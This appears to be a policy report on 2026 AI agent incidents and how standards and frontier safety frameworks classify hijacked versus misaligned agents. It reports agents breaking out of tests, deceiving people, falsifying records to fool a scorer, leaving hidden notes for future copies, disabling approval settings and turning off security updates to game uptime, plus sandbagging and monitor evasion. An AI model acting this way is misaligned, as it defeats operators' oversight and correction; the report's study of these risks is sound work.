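Others attribute the incidents to engineering faults in unusual tests. The developers had asked the models to hack, removed the filters that would have stopped them, set some of them impossible tasks and, in Anthropic's case, given them false information about where they were. These are ordinary mistakes or deliberate choices that an organisation can reverse. The security specialist Bruce Schneier read the instructions AISI had given its agents and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He compares them to a genie that grants wishes exactly as worded.

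Anthropic calls the models' behaviour in its own summer incidents misaligned but narrow, because the models kept working on the exercise, never tried to coordinate with other agents and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. Its later review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, found that models had used configuration errors in recent internal tests, but found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside systems.

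The engineering explanation accounts well for the agents' opportunities but less well for their choices. If the small firm forgot to lock its approval settings and its assistant switched them off to pay a bill, the firm should lock the settings, but it would also have learned something about the assistant. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. AISI's agents deceived people even in some runs with correct instructions. Schneier's loopholes don't rule out misalignment either, because misalignment includes using means that nobody intended, even if no written rule forbids them, just as the small firm has no rule against splitting invoices.

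However, a hundredfold fall under ordinary product settings is too large to dismiss. It suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the setting and that existing safeguards suppress most of it in current models. The incidents are still examples of the kind of failure that worries people about advanced AI. Whether such failures could grow into loss of control depends on further premises, and the evidence for those is uneven.

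### What loss of control would also require

The **capability** premise is that a system would be able to defeat human control in general, not only the containment of one test. This premise gained the most support in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get through the defences of two technology companies. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged that agents in use in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's permission. But OpenAI's agents could not keep what they had taken. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of them noted the error and waited.

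A system would also have to keep pursuing an unwanted aim from one task to the next, even when people tried to change it. The Hugging Face agents were persistent within their test. They worked for days after they had the right codes, and agents that were running out of time passed their notes to successors. Some volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chances of success to help the others. But nearly everything they did was aimed at passing ExploitGym, and there is no evidence that they kept pursuing that aim after the test.

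Evidence of more durable aims comes mainly from experiments. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, saw a version of Claude 4 leave hidden notes for future copies of itself to undermine its developers' intentions, but judged that the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo's results also varied widely, and more capable models schemed less on some tasks and more on others. In simulations by Anthropic, models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the blackmail seen in earlier simulations. There is therefore some evidence for this premise, but it is uneven, and nobody has shown a deployed model holding a hidden aim over months.

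**Failure of correction.** Finally, people would have to fail to notice the problem, or fail to stop and repair the system. They have done both in every case so far. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI stopped its tests and locked away the research model, though its alarm came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had rebuilt their message board. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Many involved deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

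The Hugging Face agents came closer than that. They learned to make a record show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. All those they found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not manage to rewrite records of what they had already done. A more capable system might, which would matter because developers rely on those records to find out what went wrong. This premise has the least direct support, but past success in correcting weaker systems is also limited evidence about stronger ones.

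### What experts estimate

Estimates of the chance of the worst outcome differ widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Estimates were lower in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38%.

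These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they can't be compared directly. Both the survey and the tournament predate the incidents of 2026.

Informed people can reach very different estimates of the risk by assigning different probabilities to the three premises. The probability of losing control is roughly the chance that systems become capable enough, multiplied by the chance that such systems have persistent unwanted aims, multiplied by the chance that correction then fails. Someone who puts these at 90%, 50% and 25% gets about 11%. Someone who agrees about capability but puts the other two at 10% and 5% gets about 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, and extinction would require a further step after loss of control. July's events bore most directly on capability, where these two people already agreed, so both could accept every fact about Hugging Face and still disagree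 about as much as before.

Misalignment has a present form and a long-run form, and a framework has to weigh them separately. In the present form, agents cheat, exceed their permissions or deceive people to finish a task. Organisations can handle this much as they handle prompt injection, by counting incidents, estimating costs and checking whether a fix works. The long-run form is permanent loss of control, which has never happened, so estimating its probability requires an argument about what AI systems will aim for and whether people can correct them. Incident counts can inform that argument but not settle it. Anthropic (2025) separated the two forms when it assessed its summer 2025 models for "sabotage risk". It considered only autonomous actions that could contribute significantly to a catastrophe, and excluded everyday faults such as writing a program merely to pass its tests.

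A framework that uses present-day misalignment to measure long-term risk can overestimate or underestimate that risk. A rise in minor incidents may mostly mean that more people are using agents. A fall in Gray Swan's cheating rates would be good news for a firm choosing an office assistant, but it would be weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would let people correct it.

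## How do public standards cover both in one document?

Public bodies have had to write guidance on AI agents while experts still disagree about how serious misalignment will become. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 cover both security threats and misalignment, each in a different way. A US request for information sorts risks by the damage they could do. Guidance from the security agencies of five countries sorts them by where the weakness is. An EU code of practice lists a few severe harms that developers of the most advanced models should always assess.

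Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers and judges it by uptime, the share of time the servers are running. Security updates require restarts, which reduce uptime, so the agent turns the updates off. Its score improves, but the servers become easier to break into as flaws go unrepaired.

### Sorting by damage: the US request

In January 2026, NIST asked developers, users and security researchers how to secure AI agents. Its request for information imposed no duties on anyone, but it set out what NIST regarded as a security risk. NIST set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks, and focused on risks that come from having an AI model inside the system.

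Some of these risks involve an attacker, who may inject prompts while the model is running or corrupt its training data. Others come from a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately builds into a model. NIST also included models that no one has tampered with but whose misaligned behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as models that exploit loopholes in their instructions.

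The uptime agent belongs with these untampered models. Its behaviour threatens availability because the servers are missing security updates, even though they are running more than before and no data has leaked. NIST's wording covers behaviour that poses a threat as well as behaviour that has already done damage.

If the test is damage, a company can treat the disabled updates as a security problem before it knows why its agent disabled them. This helps because the company would have trouble distinguishing scheming from ordinary error, as did the researchers who collected reports of scheming from X. The company also doesn't have to decide whether misalignment is a near-term or a long-term risk. NIST mentioned possible catastrophic harm to public safety, for example through chemical or biological weapons, in the same paragraph as everyday worries about reliability.

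The test leaves out misaligned behaviour that doesn't affect information or computer systems. An agent that flatters its user to get good ratings may give terrible advice without breaching anything. NIST also asked for comments only on agents whose actions make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The request would therefore have covered a hijacked office assistant but not the AI-assisted break-ins that the UK's cyber security centre reported in November.

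### Sorting by weakness: the Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance is for organisations that build, sell or use agents, and it divides the risks into five categories.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. Design and configuration risks come from how people set up the system, for instance if it checks an agent's permissions only at start-up. Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside services, which can spread one component's error to all the others. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or person caused a result. The remaining category, behaviour, covers ways an agent may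 act unexpectedly, do harm or become exploitable.

Misalignment and prompt injection both fall under behaviour. The agencies place the uptime agent there, as a case of specification gaming, alongside agents that hide their capabilities and agents that obey an attacker. Another of their examples shows why someone might group these problems together. A dishonest employee asks an agent to install a security patch on the company's computers and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, and this deletes the evidence of what the employee did. The person who first notices the missing logs can't tell whether an attacker asked for the deletion or the agent did it on its own. Either way, the company needs to stop the agent and restore the logs.

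The grouping is less helpful for preventing a repeat. A filter on incoming requests might catch the employee's message, but the uptime agent received no bad message. The detailed recommendations do distinguish the two cases. The agencies recommend filters and checks on everything an agent reads to guard against injected instructions, and training and tests that include security constraints alongside performance goals to guard against specification gaming. They also advise operators to give agents explicit lists of forbidden actions and to compare an agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts. A rule against changing update settings would have made the company's wishes clear to the uptime agent, but an agent may break a clear rule, as several did in July.

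The categories also overlap. The uptime agent is a privilege risk too, because somebody gave it permission to turn off updates. The documents also use the same term differently. The Five Eyes guidance classes "rogue agents" as a structural risk and uses the term for agents that an attacker has compromised, while OWASP uses it for misaligned agents. Two security teams could therefore both report a rogue agent and mean very different problems.

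The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may misbehave and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This advice is useful whatever causes the misbehaviour, and it doesn't depend on forecasts about more capable systems.

The guidance has no category for permanent loss of control, sets no capability level at which a developer should stop, and does not rank its five categories. Under the guidance, organisations should classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they have to weigh the risks themselves.

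### Listing severe harms: the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that develop AI models, but its safety and security chapter applies only to the few that develop the most advanced ones. The chapter covers systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

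Because loss of control is on the list, a developer that considers it remote still has to assess it, just as it assesses the hacking abilities its model already has. The *Code of Practice Explorer*, from the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI, reproduces the chapter's ten commitments. A developer that signs up agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risks, identify each model's risks, construct risk scenarios and test the model. It must also set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to continue developing or selling the model. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release.

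The chapter covers present-day security less than its title suggests. Cyber offence concerns attacks that people or agents carry out with a model's help, and prompt injection isn't one of the four risks. The security commitment requires protecting the model itself from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, so it doesn't address an attacker who tricks a small firm's assistant into paying a false invoice. It also doesn't apply if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download.

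The company with the uptime agent has no duties under the code, because the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. The developer of the agent's model would have some duties. If its tests showed that the model often disabled safeguards to reach a target, it would have evidence to consider when assessing the risk of loss of control. A few badly protected servers would fall far short of a reportable incident, but if the missing updates led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office within five days, or within two if the model had caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

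Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it describes come from the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in another way, but following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice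 now available* (2025).

### Two industry lists

The uptime agent could fall under either of two headings in OWASP's top ten for agentic applications. It could be an example of tool misuse, which is second on the list, because it did harm with permissions it legitimately held, or of a rogue agent, which is tenth, because it acted on its own initiative against its owner's interests.

The technology company Cisco tried to build a more complete framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, December 2025) compared existing frameworks with Cisco's new one on seven points, including supply chains and systems with many agents. OWASP's lists got full marks only for AI security, while Cisco's framework got full marks on all seven points, though Cisco did the scoring itself. The framework's first version also had a gap. It sorted technical threats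 under 19 objectives an attacker might have, so an agent that went wrong without an attacker had no natural place in it.

Cisco revised it nine months later. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* adds an objective called "Agentic Autonomy Failures", with three parts. Excessive agency means acting beyond the authority the agent was given. Goal drift means adding to the goal or replacing it, and reward hacking means producing the appearance of success. The uptime agent's behavior counts as reward hacking by this definition, and also as excessive agency if the agent had no authority over updates.

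Cisco separates these autonomy failures from goal hijacking, which now covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). A case counts as goal hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's reply or a poisoned document introduced the new direction, and as an autonomy failure if the agent changed course by itself. Cisco separates the two because they need different defences, a distinction that the Five Eyes category of behaviour blurs.

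This distinction is hard to make when agents influence each other. Cisco classifies the July attack on Hugging Face as reward hacking combined with excessive agency, which seems right for the group as a whole. But some of the agents took their new goal from messages other agents had posted, so both labels could be correct for different agents.

Cisco has also written long definitions for an AI model to use when it labels incidents. The model is supposed to judge the whole sequence of events and disregard a brief lapse that the agent corrects by itself. If the uptime agent turned the updates back on a minute later, Cisco might not count the lapse as a failure, but it would not count as self-correction if an engineer had to turn them back on. A complete repair might remove the label for the outcome, but the unauthorised change would stay on record.

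| Document | Where the uptime agent belongs | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's request, January 2026 | An untampered model that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability | Nothing; it invited comments | Misaligned behaviour that breaches no system; ordinary chatbots; cyberattacks made with agents |
| Five Eyes guidance, May 2026 | Behaviour risk, under goal misalignment | Nothing by law; it recommends limited access, human approval, monitoring and low-risk uses only | Permanent loss of control; any ranking of the five categories |
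| EU code, July 2025 | Outside the code, unless it is a sign of large-scale harm | Signatories assess four severe risks, decide what is acceptable and report to the AI Office | Organisations that only use agents; prompt injection as a risk in its own right |
| OWASP's top ten, 2025 | Tool misuse or rogue agents | Nothing; it is a checklist | A clear place for agents that misuse tools on their own initiative |
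| Cisco's revision, 2026 | Reward hacking, and possibly excessive agency | Nothing; it suggests approval steps, fixed stop conditions and independent checks of results | A clear rule for agents that lead one another astray |

Only the EU code is backed by law, but it is the least useful to the company with the unprotected servers. The documents that describe that company's problem well are all voluntary.

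### Does AI security belong inside ordinary cybersecurity?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should manage AI risks within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. AI systems are software running on hardware and connected to networks, so they face many of the same threats as any other IT. As companies build AI into more of their work, AI risks also become harder to separate from other risks. Existing frameworks already have well-tested practices and staff responsible for them.

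The uptime agent supports this argument. Many companies already restrict who can change update settings and get an alert when a server misses its patches. With either measure, the security team could have dealt with the agent without any theory of misalignment. A separate AI team might have spent weeks studying the agent's reasoning and overlooked the alert.

Responses to the US request challenged the idea that this is enough. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and accepted that least privilege and layered defences carry over to agents. But Mallah identified three gaps in NIST's existing frameworks:

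- They assume that a system has a fixed set of weak points and responds predictably to a given input. An agent that reads the web can meet an attack on any page, and may respond differently each time.
- They don't settle whose instructions should prevail when an agent's user, its developer, the platform it runs on and other agents want different things.
- They don't deal with harm that emerges from many agents interacting, each of which might pass a security check individually.

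Mallah's most persuasive example is a "synthetic insider threat", in which an agent with legitimate access pursues a misaligned goal through a series of steps, each of which it has permission to take. For example, it might gradually collect data and passwords that its work doesn't require. Conventional security tools look for intruders and broken rules, which are absent here. Mallah adds that an agent able to navigate a complicated organisation may also be able to work out how the organisation monitors it.

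The response also describes how a company can lose control of its agents in a way that no test for break-ins would reveal. The company hands more and more of a process to agents, and the employees who understood the process leave or forget how to do it. The company still has the formal right to shut the agents down, but it can no longer run the process without them.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) goes further and asks NIST to recognise "behavioral safety" as a separate security domain. It points out that testing whether an attacker can compromise a system is different from testing whether the system does harm while working exactly as designed. The distinction is sound, but the rest of the case is weaker. Its main examples are lawsuits over the deaths of people who had used companion chatbots or similar products, and NIST had excluded chatbots that don't act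 autonomously. The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, would also benefit if NIST agreed, because it wants to certify behavioural safety. Its argument from insurance deserves more attention. By its estimate, about 95% of US insurers are adopting clauses that remove generative AI from standard liability policies, and the specialist insurers starting to cover it have no common measure of how safely an agent behaves.

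The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Mallah asked for extensions to NIST's frameworks, not replacements. The Five Eyes agencies concede that rules designed for human staff don't always work for AI agents, that agents may act differently under evaluation, and that weaknesses in current tests make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Their claim is weakest for testing and strongest for access, logging and emergency response, where an agent is much like any other program or employee with an account. A firewall works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it, but a model may behave differently when inspected, so a security team that tests an agent like a firewall could get a reassuring result that means very little. A company can reasonably keep one security department, as long as someone in it has the job of looking for harmful behaviour that breaks no rule.

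### What NIST has published since the request

Since January, NIST has moved towards a similar arrangement. In May, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The slides in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, a position close to that of the Five Eyes. The workshop's findings came out in November and cover attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's summary in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) NIST listed updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents as future work.

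By then, the summer's escapes had prompted a more specific document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in October for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed advice on securing test environments, though it is voluntary.

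The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An action caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, and the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

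They also explain that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent that makes unauthorised payments may cause only a control incident, and the small firm's assistant probably caused a control incident when it split the £12,000 invoice. The uptime agent caused one when it turned off updates, even if nobody had told it to leave them on, because the definition includes implicit policies. If it had turned them off because of an instruction hidden in an email, the servers would be just as exposed, but the company would have had a cybersecurity incident instead.

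A single line of text can cause both kinds of incident. If someone's coding assistant had obeyed the instructions hidden by an agent at the UK's AI Security Institute, the assistant's owner would have suffered a prompt injection and the institute would have had a control incident. Each would have needed information from the other to understand what had happened, which is a good reason for the agencies' advice to coordinate with affected parties.

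Many of the ten practices are ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies link them to entries in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. These include limiting each agent's access, restricting its connection to the internet and rehearsing the response to an incident. Others reflect what went wrong in July. These include closing off channels that agents could use to coordinate or copy themselves, expecting agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, and recording near misses. Johnson notes that the agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and want senior executives more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

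The NSA and CISA had signed the Five Eyes guidance five months earlier. In October, they kept misbehaving agents within cybersecurity procedures but gave the problem its own definition, so in practice they adopted much of what Mallah had recommended.

NIST has also continued to treat attacks separately. On 9 November, it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), whose five authors include one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The draft updates an earlier classification of attacks on AI and, according to NIST, focuses on attacks on AI agents and defences against them. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so an agent that goes wrong without an attacker doesn't fit the scheme. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

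The January request put hijacked agents and misaligned agents in the same short list. Ten months later, NIST's detailed advice on them was in two documents with different authors and readers. A company that runs agents needs both documents, and it will have to decide for itself how much to spend on each risk.

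## How do AI developers decide which risks get thresholds?

NIST has left it to companies that run agents to decide how much to spend on each risk. The companies that develop the models face a similar decision when they write a frontier safety framework, and they make it mainly by choosing which risks get a threshold, a level of capability or risk that triggers a required safeguard or decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, covered three developers, all of which set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards proved inadequate. A company can still spend money on a risk that has no threshold, but its framework won't require it to hold back a model because of that risk.

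### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually explicit rule for choosing which risks to track. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk meets all five criteria below. OpenAI has not published a decision on prompt injection or on loss of control as such, so the last two columns apply its criteria to them.

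| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Prompt injection | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables | Doubtful at this scale | Met |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Partly met | Doubtful |
| Severe | The capability area contains "a plausible threat model" that would create severe harm | Not met by any known attack | Met |
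| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI | Doubtful | Met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable for lack of "feasible measures to remediate" | Met by a theft | Met |

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria and became Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures these capabilities each time it deploys a model that the framework covers. It also has five Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria. For these, it promises to work on threat models and tests but sets no thresholds.

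Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. High means a model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical means it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model meets the High threshold if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

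### Why prompt injection has no threshold

The £4,000 that a small firm loses to the hidden email is far below the severity criterion. It would take 25 million such thefts to reach £100 billion in losses, and even that would probably fall short of OpenAI's definition. An attack on an agent that runs part of a power grid could do much more harm than such a theft, but no confirmed attack has come near that scale.

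The outcome isn't new either, since criminals were tricking firms into paying false invoices long before 2021. However, OpenAI counts an old outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. Attacks made with AI can qualify, although the UK's cyber security centre found that the tools behind the autumn's attacks gave criminals nothing a typical attacker didn't already have. Prompt injection might qualify too, because a single email can work on thousands of identical assistants.

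Measurement is less of an obstacle, since NIST, Gray Swan and Anthropic have all published data on how often attacks succeed. But the potential for severe harm depends more on what the agent can access, which varies by customer.

Prompt injection also fits poorly with capability thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds on the assumption that the danger begins when a model becomes able to do something, but susceptibility to hidden instructions is a weakness that models have had from the start. More capable models were not reliably more resistant in Gray Swan's competition, so a developer can't expect the weakness to appear or go away at a certain level of capability.

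OpenAI's framework covers prompt injection indirectly. The company requires safeguards against models that could carry out a severe harm by themselves, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". Someone who hijacks a model that can break into hospital networks is such an adversary. One safeguard OpenAI suggests is training a model to rank its instructions by their source, which is also a standard defence against hidden instructions. Because a more capable model can do more harm when hijacked, prompt injection comes closer to meeting the severity criterion as models improve, even if the attacks succeed no more often.

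### Where misalignment ended up

Permanent loss of control meets four of the criteria almost by definition. Even the plausibility criterion is easy to meet, because it requires only a causal pathway, not a probability. Two people who put the chance at 0.5% and 11% could both describe one.

Misalignment risk is hard to measure. OpenAI can test whether a model is able to work for days without help or evade a monitor, but the risk also depends on whether the model would use those abilities against its developer. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, and one that hid harmful aims well would get the same score as one that had none.

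OpenAI divided the risk of losing control of AI into several categories. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because very fast progress could leave people unable to keep control of the system. Four of the five Research Categories cover other parts of the risk: long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without direction), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), self-replication (surviving and spreading without permission), and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological capability. OpenAI judged that the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication were not mature enough for tracking, though they might be later.

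Misalignment also appears as a way for a tracked capability to cause harm. A hostile user might direct a model to attack a bank, or a misaligned model might do it unprompted. For the second case, OpenAI lists five claims that it could try to establish:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values in new situations, without instructions.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
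- People and monitoring software would detect the harmful action and prevent it.
- The system's design denies the model the access it would need.

One or more of these must deal with every plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI knows of. However, only the High threshold in cybersecurity clearly triggers this duty. A model that reaches it needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the April 2025 version, points out this gap and favors having self-improvement trigger the same safeguards.

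The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires safeguards before a model rated High, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, can be deployed, but the agents broke out during a test. The testing method had also made them more dangerous. To measure the most an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, as the framework requires. Measuring hacking ability this way means letting a model with few restraints try to hack something, so the test itself needs safeguards.

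### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic handle the same choice

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate thresholds for misalignment, alongside those for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The misalignment thresholds concern "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out its situation and act on it unnoticed. A model reaches the first level when DeepMind can't rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is software that monitors the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when DeepMind can't rule this out even with such monitoring, and for that level the company offered a research programme instead of a safeguard. DeepMind had described its approach to misalignment as exploratory when it introduced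 it earlier that year.

Anthropic used to tie its misalignment requirements to a different capability. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. The third version, from February 2026, relies less on fixed thresholds. Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models, including sabotage by the models themselves.

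DeepMind and Anthropic deal with the same measurement problem in different ways. DeepMind's levels depend on what a model could do without being caught or stopped, so the company doesn't have to establish the model's goals. Anthropic's reports can combine many kinds of evidence, but readers have to judge a long argument, and it is harder to specify in advance what result would stop a release.

Neither document has a threshold for prompt injection. Anthropic publishes its injection test results in system cards, but a bad result has no automatic consequence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 even though attackers with 200 attempts usually succeeded against it in computer-use tests. Releasing it may have been reasonable, since customers can restrict what an agent does, but Anthropic didn't have to waive any published limit to do so.

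### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI created a separate scale for loss of control in response to legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU code of practice. The EU code requires developers to assess loss of control even if they can't measure it well. The new framework also sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) stressed that its earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, so the company now uses two definitions of a serious risk.

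The scale has three tiers. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement. One reason is that a model could reach Tier 3 because OpenAI's tests and monitoring had stopped working, in which case the results might look reassuring.

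The older framework came under strain in August. In it, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let other work continue. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

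On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Within days, OpenAI had begun to roll out the model, the first it had rated Critical in that category (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI can fairly say that it specified the safeguards, because it described them at length. But it did so in blog posts about one model, and did not set a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

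As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revision of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which states that OpenAI has no Critical models. OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) was among those who called this a rewrite, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

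Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in a test. This requirement works as a threshold for misalignment, although no framework lists it as one. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

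Misalignment has also become more important in release decisions. For a model with Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A hijacked assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its user is innocent and the model may have no unwanted aims of its own.

In late September, OpenAI extended its demands to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as organised arguments, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, doubts that they can yet be as rigorous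 as those for aviation or nuclear power, and is working on a framework to codify the practice. In October, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. After public release, the company also has to guard against users who want the model to do harm.

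One incident shows how much these controls depend on people. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitor caught it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but only after a person or program gives the order.

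### Does a threshold need a measurement?

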